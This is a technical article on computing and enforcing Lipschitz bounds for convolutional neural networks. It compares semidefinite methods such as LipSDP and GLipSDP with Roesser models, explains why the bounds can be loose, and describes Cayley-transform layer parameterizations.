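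The one-axis method showed the same trade-off in 2022. One test used three convolutional layers with random kernels of length 3, which increased the number of channels from one to three, five and then ten. For short signals, both valid variants of LipSDP gave smaller bounds than the state-space method. Beyond an input length of 15, the state-space method gave smaller bounds than LipSDP-Layer, which uses a single multiplier per layer, while LipSDP's computing time rose steeply. For ten channels and 100 positions, LipSDP-Neuron has 1,000 multipliers, compared with ten for the state-space method. In a second test, on six networks with convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, the state-space and LipSDP bounds were comparable and clearly below the product of spectral norms.

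### Depth and width

In 2024, GLipSDP's developers measured how the amount of computation grows with network size. On MNIST, they trained networks with 2, 4, 8 or 16 convolutional layers and 8, 16 or 32 channels. They then analysed only the convolutional part, where the signals stayed at 14 by 14 pixels. They ran all the computations on a notebook computer with an i7 processor.

GLipSDP and CLipSDP gave the same bounds, which were always below the product bound. On the smallest network, with two layers and eight channels, LipSDP's bound was lower still, but LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP. It could not finish any of the larger networks. The largest network in the series has 14 · 14 · 32 · 16, or about 100,000, neurons, and LipSDP's matrix would need a row for each one.

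The two Roesser methods gave the same bounds and differed only in run time. CLipSDP was slightly slower on the smallest network and fell further behind as the networks got deeper. On the 16-layer networks with 8 and 16 channels, solving many small LMIs was also faster than solving a few large ones, and the grouping of layers did not change the bound.

### Seven image classifiers

Those networks are unusually uniform. The same developers also tested GLipSDP on more typical classifiers, five for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet-5 is a classic design with two convolutional layers, two pooling layers and three fully connected layers. A name such as 2C2F means two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. FC-R18 and C-R18 are 18-layer residual networks, the first with only fully connected layers and the second with mostly convolutional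 ones.

LipSDP was too large to solve for any of the seven networks, so the developers cut each network into pieces that LipSDP could handle and multiplied the pieces' bounds. For comparison, they did the same with GLipSDP, using larger pieces. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Accuracy | GLipSDP, whole | GLipSDP, in parts | LipSDP, in parts | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 99.0% | 201.5 (126) | 237.8 (117) | 292.4 (17) | 423.7 |
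| 2C2F (MNIST) | 96.0% | 7.04 (909) | 10.46 (329) | 9.63 (7,344) | 16.06 |
| 4C3F (MNIST) | 99.2% | out of memory | 556,400 (2,659) | 13.2 million (638) | 16.2 million |
| FC-R18 (MNIST) | 97.4% | 7,265 (59) | 59,040 (4) | 127,800 (1) | 443,500 |
| C-R18 (MNIST) | 98.7% | 362 million (98) | 606 million (36) | 97.8 million (77,471) | 782 million |
| LeNet-5 (CIFAR-10) | 61.2% | 3,183 (152) | 3,501 (97) | 3,135 (22) | 4,876 |
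| 6C2F (CIFAR-10) | 68.4% | out of memory | 12.1 million (8,729) | no result | 16.9 million |

Applying GLipSDP to the whole network gave the best bound in three cases: LeNet-5 and 2C2F on digits, and FC-R18. Its bound for FC-R18 is 61 times smaller than the product bound. FC-R18 has no convolutions, so this gain comes from the residual rule and from passing a full matrix Xₖ between the layers, not from the Roesser model. Splitting FC-R18 between its residual layers raised the bound eightfold.

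On C-R18, LipSDP's bound is 3.7 times smaller than GLipSDP's, but it took 21.5 hours to compute, while GLipSDP took 98 seconds. On LeNet-5 for CIFAR-10, applying LipSDP in parts gave a bound 1.5% smaller than GLipSDP's in a seventh of the time. GLipSDP's developers suspect that its looser bounds come from its treatment of max pooling and from the Roesser model itself. GLipSDP did better on the LeNet-5 for digits, which uses average pooling. This is consistent with max pooling being a cause, though the two LeNet-5 networks also differ in their data and weights.

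On 4C3F, LipSDP had to analyse each of the four convolutional layers separately, which yields little more than each layer's spectral norm. Its bound took 638 seconds to compute and was only 19% below the product bound. GLipSDP could analyse the four layers together, and its bound is 24 times smaller than LipSDP's. On this network, analysing layers jointly mattered far more than describing each one exactly.

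The bounds range from 7 to 362 million, and test accuracy does not explain the spread. With γ = 7.04, changing a digit image by 0.01 moves the scores by at most 0.07. For the same size of change, the best bound for C-R18 allows the scores to move by almost a million. A bound that large can still be used to rank the methods, but it doesn't usefully limit how much the network's scores can change.

### What fills the memory

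An interior-point solver such as Mosek improves its solution in steps, and each step requires solving a linear system with about one equation per unknown. For m unknowns, the system has m² coefficients, and solving it takes on the order of m³ operations unless many coefficients are zero.

For the layer with a 3-by-3 kernel from 16 to 32 channels, the storage matrices and the multiplier have 2,640 unknowns, and the matrix X for the output channels adds 528. A square matrix with one row and one column per unknown has about 10 million coefficients and takes up 80 megabytes, which is easy to store. Doubling both channel numbers roughly quadruples the unknowns, which increases the memory 16-fold and the computation about 60-fold. The problem's size doesn't depend on the image size because of the Roesser model, so the number of channels is now the limiting factor.

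Wide fully connected layers need even more memory. 4C3F has two layers with 512 neurons, and a general symmetric matrix Xₖ for 512 values has 131,328 free entries. A system with that many unknowns has 17 billion coefficients, which take about 140 gigabytes if the solver stores them all. Sparsity can reduce this figure, but it helps explain why a notebook computer failed. The way the developers split 4C3F suggests the same cause, since they kept all four convolutional layers in one piece and separated each of the fully connected layers. In 6C2F they also had to split the convolutional part in two places, both next to layers with 64 channels.

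If its stride-1 layers preserve the image size, 6C2F has about 110,000 neurons and is the largest network in these tests. AlexNet, which popularized deep learning for photographs in 2012, has about 650,000. The bound for 6C2F comes from five separate pieces and is only 28% below the product bound.

### Faster estimates for deeper networks

The figures from 2023 and 2024 reflect general-purpose solvers on small machines, and much of the later work tries to avoid solving the full program. *ECLipsE* (2024), the predecessor of ECLipsE-Gen-Local, goes through a fully connected network layer by layer. *ECLipsE* (2024) reports tests on networks with random weights, up to 100 layers deep and 100 neurons wide. Dividing the product bound by the ECLipsE bound gives the improvement:

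| Neurons per layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers | 75 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.62 | 3.76 |
| 40 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.53 |

The improvement grows with depth and shrinks with width. For a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound falls from 95.3 to 57.7, a factor of 1.65, or about half a percent per layer. This is far less than the factor of about π per activation layer in Scaman and Virmaux's idealized case.

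Tests on random weights may understate how much an SDP can tighten the bounds for trained networks. GLipSDP improved on the product bound by a factor of 2.3 for 2C2F, which has only four layers with weights. Among the random networks, only narrow ones with at least 50 layers show an improvement that large. The comparison is rough because the methods and architectures differ, but training probably creates structure between layers that an SDP can use, unlike a product of norms.

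ECLipsE requires convolutions to be unrolled into Toeplitz matrices, which makes the layers very wide. A layer with 32 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 32,768 neurons, and a general matrix Xₖ of that width would have over 500 million free entries. Of the methods compared here, only CLipSDP, GLipSDP and their one-axis forerunner work directly on the kernel.

In September 2026, semidefinite conditions still typically grew with the total number of neurons, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. The paper lists four ways researchers have reduced the computation needed for Lipschitz estimates: exploiting sparsity, splitting the semidefinite program, using first-order optimization and building the bound up from layers. First-order methods follow gradients instead of factoring the large linear system, so they need less memory per step but usually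 many more steps. The paper's networks are fully connected, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review from July 2026, also presents LipSDP for fully connected networks in its account of convex relaxations.

Restricting a bound to inputs from a limited region can also make it smaller. ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes such local bounds. For example, f(u) = ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − 10) has slope 2 once u exceeds 10, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. If u is a pixel value between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always off and the local constant is 1. In a larger network, if a ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the region, its slope range narrows from [0, 1] to a single value, which makes the quadratic constraint exact for that neuron. The local bound is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the region.

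### How far below the bound the true constant may lie

A small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is not necessarily tight, but comparing it with a lower bound helps to judge the gap. For any two distinct inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound. Searching for a pair with a large ratio gives a tighter empirical lower bound.

For a ReLU network, there is a more efficient way to find a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than trying pairs of inputs. Each input switches some neurons on and the others off, and as long as this pattern stays the same, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. The spectral norm of that matrix is the most the network can stretch a small change to the input, so the Lipschitz constant is at least as large. One can compute this norm at many inputs, keep the largest value,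 and then move the inputs to increase it further.

If the search finds a lower bound ℓ and the SDP gives an upper bound γ, the true constant lies between them, so γ is too large by a factor of at most γ/ℓ. In the absolute-value network from the last section, the slope at u = 1 is 1 and the LMI gave γ = 1, so this bound is exact. In the network with two tanh neurons, the slope at x = −1 is about 0.93, so the proven bound of 1 is at most 8% too high.

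A wide gap, such as ℓ = 5 and γ = 200, is harder to interpret because the SDP bound may be very loose or the search may have missed the worst input. More searching can raise ℓ but cannot make it a certified upper bound.

A smaller upper bound from another method also shows that a bound is loose. For C-R18, LipSDP gives an upper bound of 97.8 million, so GLipSDP's 362 million is at least 3.7 times the true value. On the 14-by-14 digits, LipSDP gives 12.0 and CLipSDP gives 23.9, so CLipSDP's bound is at least about twice the true value, provided the LipSDP run used one of its valid variants. Neither comparison measures how loose LipSDP's own bounds are.

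*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes the exact constant for very small networks with LipMIP, a method based on mixed-integer programming, which can represent the on and off states of neurons as whole numbers. One of its test networks has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Across a series of increasingly wide networks, the exact local constant rose only a little, while the absolute error of the fast estimators kept growing. A bound that rises with width may therefore reflect the estimator's error more than a change in the network. Exact methods are slow, and the same work found that reasonable upper bounds can take much less computation.

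For networks that classify photographs, these comparisons include only sampled estimates. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) estimated AlexNet's local Lipschitz constants at 500 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a maximum of 1.44. After checking whether the local values varied much within a class or for random inputs, the paper concluded that 1.44 was nearly tight. Bounds for digit classifiers run into the millions, so a value this low suggests that much of those bounds could be slack. But AlexNet is a different network with different weights, and adversarial inputs are rare in a random sample. The 500 images therefore support a lower bound of about 1.44 on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant, up to numerical error, but no upper bound.

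## Why is the bound sometimes loose?

Some of the looseness arises in a single convolution, before any activation function is involved. There we can compare the bound with the exact answer. Feed the layer a wave with frequency ω₁ down the image and ω₂ across it. Away from the edges, the output is the same wave multiplied by the matrix

F(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ K[t₁, t₂] e^(−j(ω₁t₁ + ω₂t₂)).

The largest spectral norm of F over all frequencies is the layer's Lipschitz constant over images of all sizes. For zero-padded images of a fixed size, the constant never exceeds this value, and it gets arbitrarily close as the images grow. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) takes this result from earlier work on Toeplitz matrices.

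### One storage matrix for every pattern

On one axis, the LMI always finds the peak. On two axes, the layer acts on images that oscillate across the rows at one fixed frequency ω₂ as a one-axis system running down the columns, so an exact storage matrix P₁ exists for that frequency. The best P₁ usually changes with ω₂, but the LMI uses the same P₁ for every ω₂, which can make the bound loose. P₂ causes no further loss because, once P₁ is fixed, finding P₂ is a one-axis problem.

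A small kernel shows how much this can cost:

```
K[0,0]  K[0,1]  K[0,2]        1    2    1
K[1,0]  K[1,1]  K[1,2]   =    1   −2    1
```

At frequency ω₂, the upper row scales a wave's amplitude by 2 + 2cos ω₂ and the lower row scales it by 2 − 2cos ω₂. These factors always add up to 4, so the true Lipschitz constant is 4, and the amplification of large constant images approaches it.

In the compact realization, x₁ is a single number, so P₁ is a single number p. Two patterns limit its value:

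- In a constant row, the lower kernel row sends 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 downwards, and the output is x₁ + 4u. The state x₂ is the same on entering and leaving the pixel, so its energy cancels. The pixel inequality becomes px₁² + γ²u² ≥ (x₁ + 4u)², which holds for all x₁ and u only if γ² ≥ 16p/(p − 1).
- In a row that alternates between u and −u, the layer sends 4u downwards, and the output is x₁ alone. The state x₂ only changes sign, so its energy cancels again. This requires γ² ≥ 16p.

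Raising p relaxes one condition and tightens the other. The best compromise is p = 2, which gives γ² = 32 and γ ≈ 5.66, or 41% too high. The constant-row condition is so strict because it covers an x₁ that has the same nonzero value along the whole row. Such an x₁ must come from a row above that isn't constant, so a constant row with a nonzero x₁ cannot persist down the image. The pixel inequality still has to cover this case because it involves only one pixel's states.

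The bound is never loose for a 2-by-2 kernel with one channel. The squared sizes of the kernel's two row responses are both linear functions of cos ω₂, so, by a minimax argument, a single p works for every frequency. That is why the LMI gave exactly 4 for the all-ones kernel.

The same limitation is well known in the theory of multi-axis systems. Pauli and colleagues observe that their LMI has the form of a Lyapunov inequality, the standard matrix test for stability, with the layer index as an additional time axis. For systems with several axes, control theorists commonly use one storage block per axis, which makes the test sufficient but not necessary. The bounded real lemma, the version of the test for gain, has the same limitation.

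### Why redundant states help

The compact realization passes only a weighted sum down the image. If v₀ is the pixel directly above and v₁ and v₂ are its left neighbours, that sum is v₀ − 2v₁ + v₂, and the stored energy has to be a multiple of its square. The redundant realization keeps the three pixels separately, so products of neighbouring pixels can enter the storage function. For the kernel above, with u₀ the current pixel and u₁ and u₂ the two before it, we can choose

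S₁ = 4(v₀ − v₁)²
S₂ = 8u₁² + 2(u₁ − v₁ + u₂ + v₂)².

The energy lost at each pixel is then (u₀ + v₀ − u₂ − v₂)², which is never negative, and this proves γ = 4 exactly. The energy S₁ is zero for a constant row and large for an alternating one, so in effect its weight depends on the frequency. This proof uses seven state entries instead of three.

Gramlich and colleagues had found the effect in their test on 100 random 3-by-3 kernels. Each kernel had one input and one output channel, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and they computed its gain with five methods:

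| Method | Average result | Effort as the image side d grows |
|---|---|---|
| Roesser model, compact | too high | constant |
| Roesser model, redundant | apparently exact for all sizes | constant |
| Fornasini–Marchesini model | highest of the five | constant |
| LipSDP | exact for the given size | about d¹¹ |
| Norm of the Toeplitz matrix | exact for the given size | about d⁸ |

LipSDP is exact here because a single layer has no activation function to approximate. Its condition reduces to γ²I − TᵀT ⪰ 0, where T is the Toeplitz matrix, and the smallest γ that satisfies this is the norm of T. LipSDP therefore gave the same number as the direct norm calculation, but needed far more computation.

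Gramlich and colleagues left open whether the redundant model, restricted to states that an input can produce, is always exact. They found that adding states improved the bound, and they cite a 2016 result by Scherer as related evidence. Scherer's hierarchy of relaxations becomes exact in the limit, but it was proposed for controller design and for systems with one continuous and one discrete axis. The frequency argument gives a reason to expect something similar here. If S₁ may combine m neighbouring pixels, its weight can be any nonnegative trigonometric polynomial in ω₂ of degree up to m − 1, and such polynomials can approximate any continuous positive weight. This explains why wider windows should help, but not why the smallest redundant model already seemed to be enough for 3-by-3 kernels.

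The extra states slow the solver considerably when a layer has many channels. For the 3-by-3 layer that maps 16 channels to 32, the redundant model has 3.6 times as many unknowns, which could make the solver take about 45 times as long.

### A bound for every image size

Real images are finite, and a finite image may be too small to contain the worst pattern. For the filter y[k] = u[k] + u[k − 1], we can calculate the difference exactly. Let the input have N samples and keep the full output of N + 1 samples. The matrix TᵀT then has 2 everywhere on its diagonal and 1 next to it. The half sine wave u[k] = sin(πk/(N + 1)), with k from 1 to N, is an eigenvector, because the two neighbours of each entry add up to 2cos(π/(N + 1)) times that entry. All its entries are positive, so it belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and the gain is

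√(2 + 2cos(π/(N + 1))) = 2cos(π/(2(N + 1))).

Similar calculations give 2cos(π/(2N + 1)) for same padding and 2cos(π/(2N)) for no padding. The certified bound is 2 in every case.

| Samples N | Full padding | Same padding | No padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.000 | no output |
| 3 | 1.848 | 1.802 | 1.732 |
| 10 | 1.980 | 1.978 | 1.975 |
| 28 | 1.997 | 1.997 | 1.997 |

With full padding, the excess is about 2.5/(N + 1)², so for a short kernel on an image of ordinary size it is negligible.

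The excess is larger when the kernel covers much of the image. A 9-by-9 kernel of ones on a 14-by-14 image without padding gives six outputs along each axis, and the entries of TTᵀ for one axis are 9 − |i − j|. No row of that matrix sums to more than 45, so the gain is at most √45 along one axis and at most 45 on the image. The constant for images of all sizes is 81. A 5-by-5 kernel of ones on the resulting 6-by-6 image has a gain of 9, while the constant for all sizes is 25.

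Gramlich and colleagues used these layer sizes in the network they tested on shrunken digits, where LipSDP's bound was half of theirs. The ratios don't carry over directly because trained kernels aren't all ones, but Gramlich and colleagues also suspected the large kernels. They named the transition to the fully connected layers as another possible cause.

Removing this excess requires fixing the image size and giving up the small LMI. If a network has to accept images of any size, the bound has no such excess, because it has to hold for every size.

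### The same weights at every pixel

Between layers, the chain of LMIs uses one matrix X for all pixels and no products between different pixels. This can loosen the bound much more than image size does. One example is a network that applies the same filter to 100 samples with same padding, followed by a fully connected layer with weights 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and so on. Each input sample except the last contributes to two neighbouring outputs, and the alternating weights cancel those contributions. Only the last sample affects the result, by a factor of magnitude 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1.

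The signal has one channel, so X is a single number, which the flattening rule repeats 100 times. The last layer has spectral norm 1, so X must be at least 1. The filter has a gain of 2, so the certified bound is 2, twenty times the true value of 0.1. A general symmetric 100-by-100 matrix would recover the true value, but it has 5,050 free entries. A diagonal matrix, with a separate number for each pixel, would not help because all the weights have the same size.

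With a ReLU between the two layers, the cancellation disappears if every other neuron is off. The true constant then rises to 1, so the bound of 2 is only twice the true constant. Nonlinearities easily disrupt cancellation between neighbouring pixels, which limits how much a more general X can improve the bound.

Pauli and colleagues treat the image-size effect as a special case of this restriction, because a general X would remove both. LipSDP also removes both by writing the convolutions as fully connected layers, so its smaller bound on the shrunken digits doesn't separate the effects of image size, repeated weights and the choice of realization. A compromise might let X link only nearby pixels, as the redundant realization does inside a layer.

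### Slopes that cannot occur together

The quadratic constraint allows each neuron any slope between 0 and 1, whatever the other neurons do. Consider the function

f(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u),

which is equal to u and has Lipschitz constant 1. Its slope is the sum of the slopes of the two ReLUs. As in the ReLU version of MaxMin, the two are never on together, but the constraint allows both slopes to be 1. No bound based on this constraint can be below 2. The product of the two spectral norms, √2 · √2, is also 2, so the semidefinite program gains nothing. With a plus sign between the two ReLUs, the function is the absolute value, for which the same constraint gave the exact answer. The loss therefore depends on the weights.

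One comparison suggests that the quadratic constraints can loosen the bound only slightly in a trained network. Pauli and colleagues also tested networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and searched for lower bounds. For the 18-layer residual network without convolutions, the certified bound was 13.64 and the lower bound 13.32, so the quadratic constraints and all other approximations together loosened the bound by at most 2.4%. For the residual network with convolutions, the two numbers were 101.4 and 15.3. Part of that gap may come from a search that missed the worst input. The rest could come from any of the causes above or from the diagonal weights that max pooling requires, but the contrast between the two networks makes it unlikely that the quadratic constraints alone explain the gap.

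Pauli and colleagues also list the quadratic function that links one layer to the next as a source of looseness, but their splitting theorem shows that it adds none in fully connected networks.

An exact analysis of a ReLU network must account for which neurons can be on together. A network with 60 neurons has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on-off patterns. Mixed-integer solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a guarantee for a limited region is enough, local bounds reduce the looseness with less computation.

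### Faster methods for a single layer

For one linear layer, faster methods compute the peak of F directly. With circular padding on an n-by-n image, the Fourier transform splits the large matrix into n² separate matrices, one for each frequency that fits the image. If the layer has c input and c output channels, each of these matrices is c-by-c. The largest of their spectral norms is the exact gain. The standard method takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations. *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) reduces this to n²c³ by evaluating F at each frequency directly from the kernel, without a fast Fourier transform. For 64 channels and a 224-by-224 image, the formulas differ by only about 12%, so the speedup matters mainly for layers with few channels. The method returns all singular values, which is useful for compressing a network, but a Lipschitz bound requires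 only the largest.

Power iteration is the usual way to find only the largest singular value. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a number too small to be an upper bound. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* reports that a method relying on power iteration returned 2.03 for a ResNet18 layer whose norm is at least 2.05.

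Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix G by G*G, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. After t steps, the 2^t-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the entries' squared magnitudes) is a valid upper bound. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the successive bounds are √5 ≈ 2.236, 17^(1/4) ≈ 2.031 and 257^(1/8) ≈ 2.001. On random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration sometimes needed 5,000.

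Gram iteration and a full singular value decomposition at every frequency both assume circular padding, and small differences from zero padding multiply across layers. For ResNet18, the resulting bound on the whole network was 1.47 times the one from power iteration with zero padding. For the much deeper ResNet152, the factor was 1.92. Gram iteration and the decomposition gave the same bound for ResNet18, but Gram iteration took 0.039 seconds on a graphics processor for all the convolutional layers, while the decomposition took 185 seconds.

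*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* gives two guaranteed bounds for zero padding. The first multiplies the circular result by a correction factor for peaks that lie between the sampled frequencies. For a 3-by-3 kernel on a 224-by-224 image, the factor is about 1.005 at the fifth Gram iterate. The second applies Gram iteration to the kernel itself, by convolving it with its mirror image, and does not use the image size. For the filter y[k] = u[k] + u[k − 1], the first step gives the weights 1, 2, 1. The square root of their sum is 2, which is also the LMI's bound.

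Grishina and colleagues avoid frequencies. They treat the kernel as an array with four indices and compute its tensor norm, the largest value it can produce when multiplied by one unit vector per index. For an h-by-w kernel, √(hw) times this norm is an upper bound for zero or circular padding and any image size. The bound is at most √(hw) times the true value, or 3 times for a 3-by-3 kernel. The algorithm that computes the norm can stop at a local optimum, where the result may be too small, so they advise running it several times.

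The 2-by-3 kernel from the start of this section allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Peak of the frequency response (exact) | 4 |
| LMI, redundant realization | 4 |
| Gram iteration on the kernel, two steps | 4.60 |
| Gram iteration on the kernel, one step | 4.90 |
| LMI, compact realization | 5.66 |
| Tensor norm | 6.93 |

After one step, Gram iteration gives a tighter bound than the compact LMI, and further steps bring it down to 4. The LMI is therefore not worth solving if one only needs the gain of a single layer. The same is true of a weighted gain with known weights, because one can multiply F by the square roots of the weighting matrices and compute the peak as before. The LMI becomes worthwhile when the weights are unknown and one solver has to choose them together with those of the neighbouring layers.

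## Can a layer be built to satisfy the inequality from the start?

The methods so far analyse networks that are already trained. Ordinary training does not limit the Lipschitz constant, so the certified bound can run into the millions. An engineer who needs a small bound can instead choose the bound γ before training and restrict training to networks that satisfy it.

One way is to add the LMIs to the training problem as constraints. The optimizer must then keep the weights feasible through thousands of updates, using projections or barrier functions that *LipKernel* describes as computationally demanding. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* trains under such constraints and reports a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy on handwritten digits. Its faster variant, which relaxes the constraints using random subspaces, reached a bound of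 10.3 with 97.8% accuracy.

The alternative is a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the LMI. For example, if a weight p must stay positive, we can write p = e^q and train q without a constraint, because every real q gives a positive p. For a layer, the formula must produce the kernel together with matching matrices P, Λ and X. Gradient descent then adjusts the underlying real numbers as in ordinary training, without constraints or an SDP solver.

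### The Cayley transform

The main tool is the Cayley transform. Take any n-by-n matrix Y and any m-by-n matrix Z, and compute

M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M), V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

The resulting U and V always satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I. In the smallest case, Y cancels, Z is a single number z, and the point (U, V) = ((1 − z²)/(1 + z²), 2z/(1 + z²)) lies on the unit circle. For z = ½, the point is (0.6, 0.8).

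For a fully connected layer with activation, the LMI holds if 2Λ − X − ΛWX₋⁻¹WᵀΛ has no negative eigenvalue. Factor the incoming weighting matrix as X₋ = L₋ᵀL₋, choose an invertible diagonal matrix Γ, and set

Λ = Γ², W = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL₋, X = 2ΓUᵀUΓ.

Then ΛWX₋⁻¹WᵀΛ = 2ΓVᵀVΓ. Adding X gives 2Γ(UᵀU + VᵀV)Γ = 2Λ, so the expression is zero and the LMI holds. The layer passes L = √2UΓ to the next layer, where it serves as L₋. The first layer receives γI, which brings the preset bound into the network.

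Sandwich layers use the same formula. Multiplying the layer's output by L gives √2UΓσ(√2Γ⁻¹Vᵀu + b), with the activation function between two matrices. This layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Every fully connected layer that satisfies the LMI has weights of this form, so the formula doesn't exclude any of them.

### One axis

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, extended the construction to convolutions with one axis. Their LMI has the same shape as the fully connected one. The matrix [C D], which holds the kernel, replaces W, and X₋ gives way to

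```
F  =  [ P − AᵀPA       −AᵀPB     ]
      [  −BᵀPA      X₋ − BᵀPB    ]
```

If F is positive definite, one can factor it as F = L_FᵀL_F and set [C D] = √2Γ⁻¹VᵀL_F. What remains is to find a P that makes F positive definite. In terms of T = P⁻¹, the condition is that T − ATAᵀ − BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ be positive definite. Setting this expression equal to HᵀH + εI, with a free matrix H and a small positive number ε, gives a Lyapunov equation with the solution

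T = Σ Aᵏ(BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

Control theorists call T a controllability Gramian. For a general system the sum is infinite, but here A only shifts stored inputs, which have all dropped out after r shifts. A is therefore nilpotent (Aʳ = 0), and the sum stops after r terms, so finding P takes a few multiplications and one matrix inverse.

Suppose a layer with one channel and two weights must satisfy γ = 2. Then X₋ = 4, A = 0, B = 1 and T = ¼ + h² + ε. If we ignore the small term ε, h = ½ gives P = 2, and F is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 2). With Γ = 1 and Z ≈ (0.293, 0.293), the Cayley transform gives U ≈ 0.707 and V ≈ (0.5, 0.5), so K[0] = K[1] = 1 and X = 1. This is the earlier filter u[k] + u[k − 1], for which γ = 2 is the exact bound. The gain of a two-weight filter is |K[0]| + |K[1]|, and it is at most 2 for every other setting that gives X = 1.

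Pauli and colleagues tested the method on heartbeat recordings from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, with 13,245 signals for training, as many for testing, and five classes. They then computed an upper bound for each trained network with the SDP and searched for a lower bound. Each row is an average over five networks:

| Training | Test accuracy | SDP bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
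| Weight penalty 0.05 | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 |
| Weight penalty 0.1 | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Preset bound 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Preset bound 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Preset bound 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

A preset bound of 50 barely reduced accuracy. The weaker penalty led to about the same SDP bound but reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A preset bound of 5 reduced accuracy by about ten points.

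### Two axes

For images, P consists of P₁ and P₂, and no general solution of the two-axis Lyapunov equation exists. *LipKernel* constructs a solution for convolutions using the explicit Roesser model. In this model, A₂₁ = 0, so the state x₂ does not depend on x₁ and one can choose P₂ first. The blocks A₁₁ and A₂₂ only shift entries, so both sums are finite.

The steps below compute one layer with an activation function. The example uses a 2-by-2 kernel with one channel and γ = 4, so X₋ = 16, and again omits ε.

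1. **Compute P₂.** This is the one-axis problem: P₂⁻¹ = T₂ = Σ A₂₂ᵏ(B₂X₋⁻¹B₂ᵀ + H₂ᵀH₂ + εI)(A₂₂ᵀ)ᵏ. In the example, H₂ = ¼ gives T₂ = 1/16 + 1/16, so P₂ = 8.

2. **Compute P₁.** The blocks A₁₂ and B₁ hold every kernel row except the first, and training can change them freely. Set E = B₁X₋⁻¹B₂ᵀ + A₁₂T₂A₂₂ᵀ and R = A₁₂T₂A₁₂ᵀ + B₁X₋⁻¹B₁ᵀ + E(H₂ᵀH₂ + εI)⁻¹Eᵀ. Then P₁⁻¹ = T₁ = Σ A₁₁ᵏ(R + H₁ᵀH₁ + εI)(A₁₁ᵀ)ᵏ. With A₁₂ = B₁ = 1 and H₁ = ½, R = ¼ and P₁ = 2.

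3. **Split F.** Let F₁ be the block for x₁, F₂ the block for x₂ and u together, and F₁₂ the block that links them. Here F₁ = 2, F₁₂ = 0, and F₂ has 6 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere.

4. **Choose Λ.** The block C₁ is fixed, so Λ has to adapt to it: 2Λ⁻¹ − C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ must be positive definite. Each diagonal entry of Λ⁻¹ is half the sum of the absolute values in the same row of C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ, plus δ² + ε with a free number δ. Further free numbers q can rescale the terms of the sum. In the example, δ² = ¾ gives Λ⁻¹ = ¼ + ¾ = 1.

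5. **Compute the first kernel row.** Factor 2Λ⁻¹ − C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ as L_GᵀL_G and F₂ − F₁₂ᵀF₁⁻¹F₁₂ as L_FᵀL_F. Then [C₂ D] = C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − L_GᵀVᵀL_F. With Z ≈ (−0.184, −0.260), both entries are 1.

6. **Read off the kernel and pass on L.** A₁₂, B₁, C₂ and D are the kernel in reverse order. The next layer receives L = UL_GΛ, with X = LᵀL. Here all four weights are 1 and X = 1.

These numbers reproduce the certificate found by hand for the all-ones kernel, with P₁ = 2, P₂ = 8 and γ = 4. Now suppose a training step raises A₁₂ from 1 to 2 and leaves the other free numbers unchanged. The same calculation gives K[1,1] = 2, K[1,0] = 1, K[0,1] ≈ 0.76 and K[0,0] ≈ 0.83, and X drops to about 0.71. The proven bound for this layer alone is 4/√0.71 ≈ 4.75, and large constant images reach a gain of about 4.59. The whole network keeps its preset bound because the smaller X restricts the weights of the next layer.

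Average pooling only requires dividing L by the pooling layer's Lipschitz constant. Max pooling needs a diagonal X and a modified formula. For strided convolutions, some entries of A₁₂ and B₁ have to stay zero.

A 3-by-3 layer from 16 to 32 channels has 10,848 free parameters, which produce 4,608 weights and 32 biases. Each training step also requires several matrix inverses and factorizations. After training, only the kernel and biases remain, and the layer runs as an ordinary convolution.

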